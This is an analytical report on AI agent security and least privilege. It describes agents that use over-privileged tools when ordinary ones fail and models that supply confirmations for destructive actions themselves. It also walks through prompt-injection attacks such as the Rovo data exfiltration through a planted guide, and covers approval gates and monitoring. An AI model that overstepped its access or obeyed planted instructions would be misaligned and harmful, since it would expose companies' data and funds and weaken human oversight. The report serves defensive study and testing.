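Anyone who can write to an agent once can usually write to it again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of making the model give way, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$ chance of succeeding at least once. The chance reaches 50% after 693 attempts. To keep it below 1% over 1,000 attempts, the model could give way no more than about once in 100,000 attempts. To demonstrate a rate that low with 95% confidence, a developer would need roughly 300,000 test attempts without a single success.

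A per-attempt rate of 0.1% is close to what the best models achieve. Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 attempts would mean about 0.13% per attempt if the attempts were independent.

They aren't, and the Opus 4.6 results show how far off the formula can be. At 17.8% per attempt, it predicts a 79% chance of success within eight attempts, and near certainty long before the 200th. In Anthropic's test, attackers needed all 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. Attacks probably succeeded almost at once in some scenarios and hardly ever in others, so the average describes neither group. For the same reason, the 63% above could be too high. If half of an agent's tasks had a rate of 0.2% and the other half could never be attacked successfully, the average would still be 0.1%, but 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen task would have only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once.

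Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. A person who sees an attack fail can change it, or switch to a task where the model is easier to attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, most of the defences that had looked almost perfect failed once the researchers adapted their attacks. A near-zero rate against a fixed collection of attacks is therefore very little evidence of how a model will do against an attacker who can adapt. The study tested the defences of 2025, so its results don't predict how Fable 5.2 would do. Fable 5's 0.41% in coding came from a test with adaptive attacks, which suggests that the newer models have done more than learn to recognise old attacks.

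An attacker who finds wording that works on one company's agent can also send it to every other company that uses the same model and similar tools. The first attempt that most of those companies receive has therefore already worked elsewhere.

A company has some control over $n$, the number of attempts an attacker gets. It can limit how many messages one sender may submit, and an alert on failed tool calls may let staff stop an attacker at the tenth attempt instead of the thousandth. Added safeguards also help, but only partly. They reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Outsiders get few or no attempts against an agent that reads only what staff have written, so the same model is much safer there than behind a public web form.

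### Choosing a stronger tool than the job needs

A company that gives an agent wide access relies on it to resist attackers, and also to use that access sparingly when nobody is attacking. If the agent can answer a question about a meeting by reading the calendar, it shouldn't use a tool that also opens the user's mail and files, because any mistake or later attack could then affect those too.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, used 544 simulated scenarios to test whether agents choose tools with more permissions than a task needs. Each scenario gave the agent a task and six tools, any of which could finish it alone. Three tools had ordinary permissions and three had more than necessary. In one scenario, the agent had to record an employee's new manager. It could submit the standard personnel form, or write directly to the employee database and skip the usual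 checks. The ordinary tools sometimes failed with temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

Six of the 11 models chose a stronger tool over an ordinary one in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model that companies can run themselves, did so in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made the behaviour much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool first in 5 scenarios, but that rose to 13 scenarios after one ordinary tool had failed and 35 after two had failed.

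An employee who gets an error message from the personnel system will usually try again later, whereas an agent told to finish the task tends to look for another way to do it. Models most often used administrator rights or bypassed a check, and least often extended a change to more people or systems than the task involved. In the supplier example, a brief fault in the tool for correcting addresses might lead the support agent to use a general editor for supplier records, which can also change bank details. The clerk would see a corrected address and have no reason to ask how the agent had done it.

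These models are older than the best models of late 2026, and current ones may well do better. The scenarios were also simulations with a small set of interchangeable tools, so the percentages can't be used to predict how often a deployed agent will overreach. But small and older models did worst, and many companies will keep using them to save money.

### Training, instructions and labels

Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to fix the problem. Yang and colleagues applied AgentAlign, a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, to two small models. Scores for harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5% in the first model and from 41.9% to 6.7% in the second. But over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in the first, and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the second. Updating a manager's name isn't harmful, so training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach it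 to avoid using an over-privileged tool for that task.

Training aimed at the problem did better. The researchers showed models examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with ordinary tools and penalised them for using stronger ones too soon. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on general tests. The problem still occurred in more than one scenario in four, and a company that rents a model from a large developer usually can't retrain it this way.

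An organisation can change the prompt and the tool descriptions. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models in October. In one condition, they labelled each tool, for example "write, cost 3/10" for the personnel form and "administer, cost 8/10" for the direct database change. In another, they told the model to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level after a failure. A third condition combined the two.

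The privilege labels reduced early use of stronger tools on every model that had much room to improve. The largest drop was on Qwen3.5-397B, from 38.4% to 19.1%. Labels that instead gave an irrelevant fact, the tool's typical response time, produced no such reduction, so the models were responding to the information about privilege. Most of the effect remained when the researchers replaced 30% of the values in the privilege labels with random numbers.

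The labels mainly changed the order in which models tried tools. In these runs, every ordinary tool failed on the first call and worked on the second. A model could therefore try each of the three ordinary tools once and then use a stronger one, and the original measure wouldn't count that as over-privileged, even though a retry would have worked. On Qwen3.5-397B, the labels cut early use of stronger tools by 19.3 percentage points, but late use rose by 15.1. The original measure can miss much of the use of stronger tools. With no labels or instruction, Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on it but used a stronger tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios.

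The share of scenarios that a model finished without ever using a stronger tool is more informative.

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

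The instruction accounted for most of the effect, probably because it called for retries, which a label doesn't. For GPT-5.2 and Claude, adding labels to the instruction made the result slightly or clearly worse. Claude's low figures have a different cause from Kimi's. Claude usually tried each ordinary tool once, received three errors, and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately not used the stronger tools. A company would probably prefer that to a change made with administrator rights, although the task is still not done.

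The two studies disagree about Llama-3.1-8B, which made over-privileged choices in 55.9% of scenarios in the first and 12.9% in the second, where it often called tools that didn't exist. Results this sensitive to the software running the test are a poor basis for deciding how much access a particular agent can have. Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels as a low-effort addition to enforcement outside the model, and want them to come from a source that nothing in the agent's input can alter. Otherwise, a stranger able to edit a tool's description could give the most dangerous tool the lowest-privilege label.

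### Wider access or higher stakes

Whether more resistant models make a company safer depends on how much access it gives them. If an agent's access stays the same and attacks succeed a fortieth as often, the company is much safer, and some of its precautions may no longer be worth the trouble. But companies may respond to better models by giving them more to do. The expected loss is roughly the number of attempts times the success rate times the harm from one success. If attacks succeed a fortieth as often but the agent can reach 40 times as much money or data, the expected loss stays the same. The losses also become rarer and larger, which is worse for a company that could absorb many small losses but not a single big one.

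For some work, models can be relied on to hold back. An agent that labels internal tickets gets few messages from outside, and staff can reverse anything it does within a minute. If the model gives way to one attack in several hundred, requiring approval for every label would waste more time than it saved. The same rate is much less reassuring for an agent that reads a public inbox and can pay suppliers, because attackers can try as often as they like and need to succeed only once.

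Resistance to attack also varies between models and versions. In PromptArmor's test, attacks succeeded against Kimi K3 31.4% of the time and against the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 50.0% of the time. A company that upgraded for better coding could have become easier to attack without changing any permissions. If it relies on the model's resistance, it has to repeat its tests at every upgrade and whenever someone switches a routine job to a cheaper model. Withholding a tool or narrowing a credential limits what an agent can do whichever model it uses.

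Developers themselves add safeguards beyond training. OpenAI says its main means of preventing misbehaviour is alignment, the training that makes a model behave as intended, but it also monitors all tool use in GPT-6 Astra's external deployment for signs of misalignment, which takes significant computing power. This monitoring is aimed more at the model's own misbehaviour than at injected instructions, but the case for adding safeguards also applies to a company's agents. One complication is that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

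Better resistance to hidden lines also doesn't help with the visible request in the supplier's message. The company still needs the phone call or the supplier portal to find out who is asking for the change.

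## Whether the boundaries hold in use

If a company relies on its own settings rather than a model's restraint, those settings can be wrong too. It may trust a tool that is marked read-only but can write, or check for forbidden changes at a point an attacker can bypass. It may switch off a feature but leave part of it running. Settings that were once correct may also become too permissive when somebody adds a permission or a vendor updates a tool.

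### Labels that nobody checks

The read-only and destructive labels in MCP come from whoever wrote the tool, and nothing in the protocol verifies them. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this when reviewing the original proposal, according to the protocol's maintainers. He thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered how they would use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable".

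Tools often have no safety labels. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installed servers at random from the official registry and tried to start each one once. The 195 that ran offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no safety labels. Each server labelled either all its tools or none, so a missing label reflects the developer's habits rather than anything about the particular tool. In a hand-picked sample of better-known servers, the unlabelled share was 41.5%. A company that has tried only popular servers will therefore expect more labels than it is likely to find elsewhere.

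A missing label does little harm if the agent's software treats unlabelled tools as dangerous, but most software doesn't check the label. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined 41 popular open-source applications and developer kits that connect agents to tools. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive didn't change whether the program asked the user before calling it. Some of these programs asked with or without the label, and the rest didn't ask even when the label was there.

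Yao and colleagues also calculated the effect of having all these programs ask the user about every tool not labelled as safe. They paired a sample of destructive tools with each of the 25 applications. With default settings, the application let the tool run without a person's approval in 60.7% of the pairs. The cautious rule would cut that to 5.4%, all involving destructive tools that their developers had labelled read-only or non-destructive. The true figure is higher, at least 10.6% across all 41 programs, because the automated search used to build the sample missed most destructive tools. Users would also be interrupted much more often. For tools that the search had wrongly suspected of being destructive, the share of pairs in which the application prompts the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

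Tool descriptions, which a company could rely on instead, have the same weakness. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare the descriptions and code of tools on 2,214 servers. They found mismatches in 9.93% of the tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one mismatched tool. Many of these tools did less than described. About a quarter of the mismatches, affecting roughly 2.5% of all tools, were side effects that the description left out. In one illustration, a weather lookup also saves the city to the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Human reviewers checked 200 of the reported mismatches and rejected eight.

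A company should therefore test the tools it uses and label them itself. A tester can run each supposedly read-only tool on a copy of the system, compare the records before and after, and watch for unexpected network connections. A search tool that adds a record isn't read-only. A tool that passes may still write when given different input, so the company also needs to withhold write permission in the underlying system.

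### A read-only mode in the wrong layer

AWS publishes a connector that lets agents query PostgreSQL, a widely used database. In its read-only mode, the connector inspected each query and rejected any that matched a list of forbidden inputs. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) disclosed on 4 September that the list was incomplete. An attacker could change data that was supposed to be read-only by planting a crafted query in content that a legitimate user submitted through the connector.

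Five days later AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described a second fault in the same check. On some databases that customers ran themselves, it could let an attacker run commands on the host machine, but only if the connector had logged in with a role allowed to run such commands. AWS fixed both faults in version 1.1.7.

The connector had to work from the text of a command, before the database ran it. SQL can express an operation in many ways, and an attacker needs only one that is missing from the connector's list. The database can refuse the operation itself if the role lacks permission, however the command is written. AWS calls a dedicated role with minimal privileges "the strongest control" and keeps the connector's list as a second layer. For read-only use, it also recommends switching on read-only transactions. These are useful because a role that can only select data may still be able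 to call a stored function that writes with its owner's permissions.

OpenAI's general rule is to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. In the supplier example, the billing system itself should reject the new bank account.

To test this boundary, the tester uses the agent's credential directly, without the agent or the connector, and tries to change a record that the credential shouldn't be able to change in a test copy of the system. The system should return a permission error. Asking the agent to make the change is a much weaker test, because a refusal may show only that the model declined this time. The tester should confirm that a permitted read succeeds, because a broken connection would also block the write. The test copy must be separate from the live data, unlike Lemkin's development database on Replit.

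### A setting that left a route open

Atlassian's Rovo agent works across the company's work-tracking tool, Jira, and its shared-document tool, Confluence. In August 2026, PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* showed that Rovo could still reach the web after an administrator had switched off its web search for the whole organisation. An administrator might reasonably expect that setting to block all web access.

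In the demonstration, a user uploads a guide found online and asks Rovo to organise the team's Jira tickets. The guide contains hidden instructions for Rovo to add the contents of tickets and documents to a web address on the attacker's site, then open that address. Opening it records the data in the site's log. Rovo doesn't ask for approval, and a user who reopens the chat later sees only sensible suggestions about the tickets.

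The web search setting didn't stop this, because it left the tool for opening search results enabled. That tool would open any address, including one that Rovo had composed itself. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May and received a case number and thanks. It then heard nothing for over two months, despite sending several reminders, and published while Rovo was still vulnerable.

The administrator wanted to stop data from leaving, but the setting controlled only one of the ways it could leave. A company would do better to start from the effect it wants to prevent and list every tool that could cause it. As with Copilot, customers can't block Rovo's outbound traffic themselves, so they also need to limit what Rovo may read, including data from connected services, which the attack could also take.

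To test such a setting, an administrator can switch it off and ask the agent to open an address that contains a made-up code word and is on a server the company controls. The server's log shows whether the request went out. The administrator should repeat the test with an image, because Rovo also displayed images from addresses in its answers. If the log stays empty because the model declined, the route may still be open. The administrator then has to find out which tools the agent still has, or ask the vendor.

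### Access that grows

A boundary that passes its tests can weaken later without anyone deciding to weaken it. Microsoft describes a pattern in which a reader role gains write access when a team wants the agent to fix what it finds. It also warns about teams that grant an owner or administrator role to get a pilot running and never revisit it once the pilot works. Microsoft recommends regular access reviews, and a new approval whenever an agent's work changes materially.

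Tools can gain powers too, sometimes through a change that looks trivial. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, give an example from Desktop Commander, a server with a tool for running commands. In one release the tool accepted a command and a time limit, and in the next it also accepted the name of a shell, the program that interprets the command. Every earlier call still worked, so the change was backward compatible. But a company that had approved certain commands for one shell could no longer be sure what they would do, because they might now run in a different one.

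Ameur and colleagues compared successive releases of 39 public servers and found 580 cases in which a tool's accepted inputs had changed while old calls stayed valid. In 412 of them, the tool accepted something it hadn't before. At least 76 added or widened an input that affects what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the action runs. Most of these serious changes came from a few servers, so the figures show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

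The researchers found no evidence that any of eight clients and security scanners asks for approval again when a tool's inputs widen, though they couldn't settle the question for two of the eight. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a security census of MCP servers, notes that the official registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions, so it won't alert a company to a change in what a tool does either.

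OpenAI advises blocking new actions until their owner has reviewed them. To do this, a company has to save each tool's definition when it approves the tool and compare it with the current definition before use. Reviewing every change could become tedious, so Ameur and colleagues counted how many new approvals different rules would have required across their sample.

| When the owner has to approve again | Approvals | Weakness |
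|---|---|---|
| Any change to the inputs or description | 2,004 | Includes harmless rewording |
| Any change to the inputs | 1,197 | Includes changes that only narrow what the tool accepts |
| Only changes that break old calls | 617 | Misses most widened inputs, including the new shell option |
| Changes that may let the agent enter something new | 645 | Needs software that can compare the definitions |

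The last rule requires about half as many approvals as reviewing every change to the inputs. No rule in the table can detect a change to a tool's code if the tool's definition stays the same. If a tool runs on a company's own machines, the company can install a fixed version and choose when to update it. A vendor that hosts a tool can change the code at any time, which is another reason to limit the credential the tool receives.

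A company can test its review process with a harmless update on a test server. The update adds a write tool to a previously read-only connector and broadens what one input on an existing tool accepts. The process fails if the agent can use either change before a person approves it.

### Permissions that combine across agents

Even a careful review of each agent separately can miss dangers that arise when two agents interact. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that an assessment of an agent's reach should include the permissions of every agent it can influence. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages.

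Suppose a company has these two agents:

| Agent | Can read | Can write or send |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll agent | Salary records | Files in a shared folder |
| Investor agent | Files in the shared folder | Email to people outside |

Confidential data can leak even when every agent stays within its permissions and no attacker is involved. For example, a payroll agent might save monthly staffing totals in a shared folder, and an investor agent might email them to shareholders. The payroll agent can't send anything outside the organisation and the investor agent can't open the salary records, so each would probably pass a review. But if the payroll agent saves its full working spreadsheet beside the totals one month, and the investor agent attaches the newest file, shareholders will receive everyone's salary.

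Parisel's method finds this by adding the investor agent's permissions to the payroll agent's, because the folder connects them. The combined set includes reading salaries and sending mail outside. Parisel then scores how far apart two permissions lie in the organisation. The company arranges its resources in a tree, with departments as branches. If the closest branch that two resources share is $D$ levels below the top, the score is

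$$F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

where $F$ runs from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Salary records belong to human resources and outgoing mail to communications, so they meet only at the top of the tree, and $D = 0$. With a multiplier of 1.75, which Parisel uses for highly confidential resources, the score is $1.75 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.875$. Parisel's own worked example allows no pair above 0.5 within one agent's reach, so the payroll agent would fail.

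The theory also has a filter that could hide this leak. To focus on the most important links between agents, Parisel drops any link that scores below a threshold. For agents that share a folder, the score compares only what the first agent writes with what the second reads. Here both are the same folder, so the score is zero, and any threshold above zero removes the link. The salaries don't affect the score, because the payroll agent only reads them. Parisel intends ordinary access controls to govern such local exchanges, but here they had allowed the leak. A company with only a few agents could set the threshold to zero and examine every link.

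The company can also find the leak without scores by using the reachability test for outsiders' text to trace data going out. It starts at the salary records and follows the arrows to see whether they lead to an outbound channel. It can then remove the link by giving the payroll agent a private folder and having ordinary software copy only the totals into the shared folder.

To test the result, the company adds an invented employee with an unusual name to a test copy of the salary records, lets both agents do their normal work, and searches the outgoing mail for the name. If the name appears, salary data can still reach outgoing mail. If it doesn't, the agents may just not have leaked the data yet, so the company still needs to check the permissions themselves. The graph may instead flag combinations that would never occur, because it doesn't account for timing or workflow.

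### What organisations do in practice

Many companies seem to be loosening control over agents before they can see everything the agents do. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. 70% said they let AI make decisions and take actions that would have required a person's approval a year earlier, though they may still require approval for others. 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

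Most respondents agreed that limiting access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when they had to name their two main controls, only a quarter chose defining what an agent may do, fewer than chose any other control. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security company, told Zorz that organisations intend to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio sells software that limits which systems can reach one another, so these results suit its business, and it may well have sponsored the survey.

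Code is firmer evidence than survey answers, though it covers a different population. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub and found that 90.8% kept logs, but only 37.2% made tool calls wait for approval. Some of the applications are probably hobby projects, so companies' own software may do better.

Part of the explanation is that developers on each side expect the other side to ask for confirmation. Yao and colleagues quote the developers of one server who skip confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Yet 32 of the 41 programs they examined had no approval step by default. The researchers also found 168 destructive tools that try to ask the user by default, but 130 of them could still run if the agent's software couldn't pass the question on. Thirty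 of those ran without any confirmation, and the other 100 accepted a confirmation that the model could supply.

The researchers gave the agent a list to read that contained a planted instruction to delete a second record. Four inexpensive models deleted the record in 479 of 960 runs, and a fifth never did. Where the tool required confirmation, the four models often supplied it themselves, even when the planted text hadn't told them to. A company should therefore test an approval gate by requesting a change and leaving the confirmation question unanswered. If the change still goes through, the gate doesn't depend on a person's approval.

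Few organisations are well prepared for a boundary to fail. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports another survey, in which 46% of organisations couldn't easily produce a complete record of what an agent had done over the past 30 days. Only 32% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work.

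A company can measure this during the same tests. A tester attempts a forbidden action in the test environment without warning the staff who monitor the agents. Those staff then have to notice the attempt, work out from the logs which agent acted and for whom, and revoke the agent's credential. The tester then tries the credential again to confirm that it no longer works.

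## What separation costs in finished work

A boundary can pass all these tests and still stop an agent from finishing legitimate work. The rule that blocks a fraudster's account number also blocks a supplier's real one until somebody checks it. If a control interrupts work too often, people turn it off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on a mode that approves every action, because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

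### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most of the figures on lost work come from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four workplaces: a team on Slack, a travel agency, a bank, and an office with mail, calendar and files. An agent gets one of 97 tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and the tools to do it. The researchers can plant an attacker's instruction, such as to send as much money as possible to another account, in the data the agent will read. Pairing tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 test cases.

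Ordinary code checks the agent's answer and what changed in the workplace to decide whether the agent finished the task and whether the attacker succeeded. Code does this instead of a model because a model might follow instructions in the planted text. Each design gets a task completion rate without attacks, a task completion rate under attack, and an attack success rate.

### Results on older models

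Costa and colleagues tested FIDES mainly with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so their figures are dated. FIDES and its rules cut the number of successful planted attacks from 152 to zero. But when there were no attacks, average task completion across the four workplaces fell from 84% to 50%.

The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent, which finished only 42% under the same kind of rules but without FIDES's way of hiding text. That comparison is useful to a company that has already decided to enforce such rules. The drop from 84% to 50% in tasks completed is more relevant to a company that is still deciding.

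About 24 of those 34 lost points came from hiding outside text from the planning model, before any rule had refused a call. GPT-4o often mixed up the names of the hidden values. OpenAI's o1, also from 2024, handled them better and raised completion in the travel agency from 41% to 68%, so some of the loss was due to GPT-4o.

The main tests in *Progent* (2025) also used GPT-4o. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent finished about as many tasks as before. The researchers assumed a careless user who approves every request for wider permissions, though such requests made up only 6% of the changes to the agent's policy. When *Bounded Agents* (2026) reran Progent's code with hand-written policies, no attacks succeeded. Under attack, the agent finished 59.7% of the banking cases and 88.5% of the office ones.

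*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance in its original results as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, while Kolluri and colleagues put the performance loss from designs like CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30%.

### Results on newer models

In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks on newer models, with and without each of five designs. In a separate test, they gave each design thousands of single tool calls and recorded which ones it allowed. Some were calls the task entitled the agent to make, and others were calls the agent didn't need, including those AgentDojo's attackers want it to make.

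The table covers CaMeL, Progent and the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In auto mode, a second model rather than the user reviews risky actions. FIDES wasn't among the five designs.

| Design | Model running the agent | Tasks completed, without and with the design | Legitimate calls refused | Attacks the design would have allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.6% and 87.6% | 22.7% | 34 of 609 |
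| CaMeL | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.6% and 64.9% | 41.5% | 16 of 609 |
| CaMeL | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.3% and 73.2% | 41.2% | 16 of 609 |
| Auto mode | Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.4% and 89.0% | 1.3% to 2.5%, on a smaller set | 74 of 581 |

The last column counts attacks for which the design would have allowed every call the attack needed, though a model might still have ignored the planted text. Progent could refuse more than a fifth of the legitimate calls without losing a task because the agent could skip the refused calls or make them at another point. Each completion figure comes from a single run of 97 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little.

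In one banking task, a landlord's notice says the rent will rise by 100, and the user asks the agent to adjust a standing order of 1,100. CaMeL blocked the change to 1,200, probably because the amount depended on a file that an outsider could have altered, so the user has to change the order by hand. Progent allowed the change, but would also have allowed 12,000 or zero, so a misread notice could cost a lot of money.

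A larger drop in task completion doesn't necessarily mean better protection. AC4A, another of the five designs, left about as much unneeded access open as Progent did, yet completion fell from 85.6% to 50.5%.

### Easier and harder tests

Some current models resist AgentDojo's standard attacks so well that a test mostly measures how much legitimate work a defence blocks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two such models on 20 pairs of banking tasks and attacks, and no attack succeeded even without a defence. A strict list of permitted payments cut the share of tasks completed without attacks from 100% to 80%, because it blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. The test can't have contained many different tasks if one payment lowered the rate by 20 points, but every company has to pay new suppliers at some point. The list also blocked seven calls that served the attackers, so the models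 hadn't ignored the planted text completely.

*AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks instead of reusing a fixed set. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a detector called PIGuard stopped all the standard attacks but cut task completion from 89.5% to 54.4%, and the generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. A company that buys a filter to avoid losing work through separation may therefore lose just as much.

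The loss also depends on how much of the task the user leaves unspecified. In AutoDojo's banking tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, with no defence in place, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when outside text had to determine the action and 13.9% when the user had specified everything. FIDES fails many banking tasks of the first kind by design, because they require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Some of the work that separation blocks is therefore work a cautious company wouldn't want an agent to do unattended.

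Separation reduces performance more when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write down in advance what to do if a cookie banner appears or a browser is already open. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, although some small models improved.

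### Whether reviewers catch bad actions

An approval gate can let blocked work go ahead, but it takes up a person's time and only protects the company if that person pays attention. People often cite the fact that Claude Code's users accept 93% of permission prompts as evidence that reviewers don't. The figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, though *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* attributes it to "one vendor". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the share at 97% in August 2026.

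An approval rate doesn't show how careful people are. If 3% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of all requests. A reviewer who rejects 3% at random has the same approval rate but catches almost none of the harmful ones. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they check some requests more carefully than others. But a user may reject a plan simply because they'd prefer a different approach.

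Anthropic tested whether reviewers catch bad actions by giving 1,053 paid testers a coding exercise and replacing one permission prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also had less to lose than real developers, because they weren't working on their own code.

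People did better in a smaller study whose researchers had no product to sell. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name in the request all look fine.

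| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The call, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant earlier steps linked to the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

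More information helped a lot. Linking the steps may have helped further, but that difference could be due to chance. Even with the best display, the volunteers let through almost a quarter of the unsafe actions, although half the requests they saw contained one. An employee who sees one bad request among hundreds will probably be less alert.

The better displays also take longer to read. Sixty approvals a day would take about 16 minutes with the short description and 33 with the linked steps. These figures exclude the time a request waits before anyone opens it, which may be the longest part of the delay for a customer.

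A model can review actions instead, with much less delay. Anthropic found that auto mode, which works this way, wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, and the agent can usually recover from a block by trying another way. But auto mode also missed 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It rarely gets in the way partly because it permits more, and Sharma and colleagues found that it left about three times as much unneeded access open as CaMeL or Progent.

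### Running two agents instead of one

Dividing work between agents adds work and expense that a completion rate may not show. The company has to set up and maintain each agent separately, and test each agent's boundary and the handoff between them. Running costs roughly doubled in Hu and colleagues' two-agent system for fixing bugs. In *Progent*, a coordinator and six specialists finished slightly fewer AgentDojo tasks than a single agent did, but slightly fewer attacks succeeded too.

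Handoffs also need their own checks, which take time. Claude Code's auto mode checks a task when one agent delegates it to another, then checks the second agent's actions when the results come back.

A strict handoff also removes information, which reduced the number of successful fixes by Jacob and colleagues' bug fixer by about a third. In an office the loss may be less obvious. Suppose a customer writes that a replacement part is late and that their production line has stopped without it. The outward agent's form records a late delivery and an order number. The internal agent issues a refund and closes the ticket, so the company would count the task as completed even though the customer needed a courier.

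### Fewer gates, on actions nobody can undo

Designers who accept that people tire of approval prompts often propose that a company ask only about serious actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate of this kind, which sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much harm a mistake would do.

Refusals fell over a long session in Anthropic's study, which supports this. A finance clerk who sees three changes of bank details a day has time to call each supplier, but probably wouldn't have time if the same queue also contained 200 ticket labels.

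But asking less often can weaken protection without reliably saving time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or rejected each action individually, some relied on a model's review, and some set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than individual approval did. They also didn't reliably save time once setup time was included.

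Most participants had put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules, 133 did so because a person approved them when asked. A company that wants fewer approval gates therefore has to settle some questions in advance. For example, it could use the rule "never send customer data to a new address" instead of "ask before sending", which leaves the decision to whoever is at the screen.

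A reviewer approving the last, irreversible step also needs to know what happened earlier. The auditor's file became dangerous when the agent copied the raw rows into it, a step anyone could have undone and few companies would require approval for. The request to send the file has to show where its contents came from. Even when the steps were linked, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 7 of the 30 unsafe actions that depended on a chain of earlier ones, the same number as with the plain log.

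### What a fair comparison would measure

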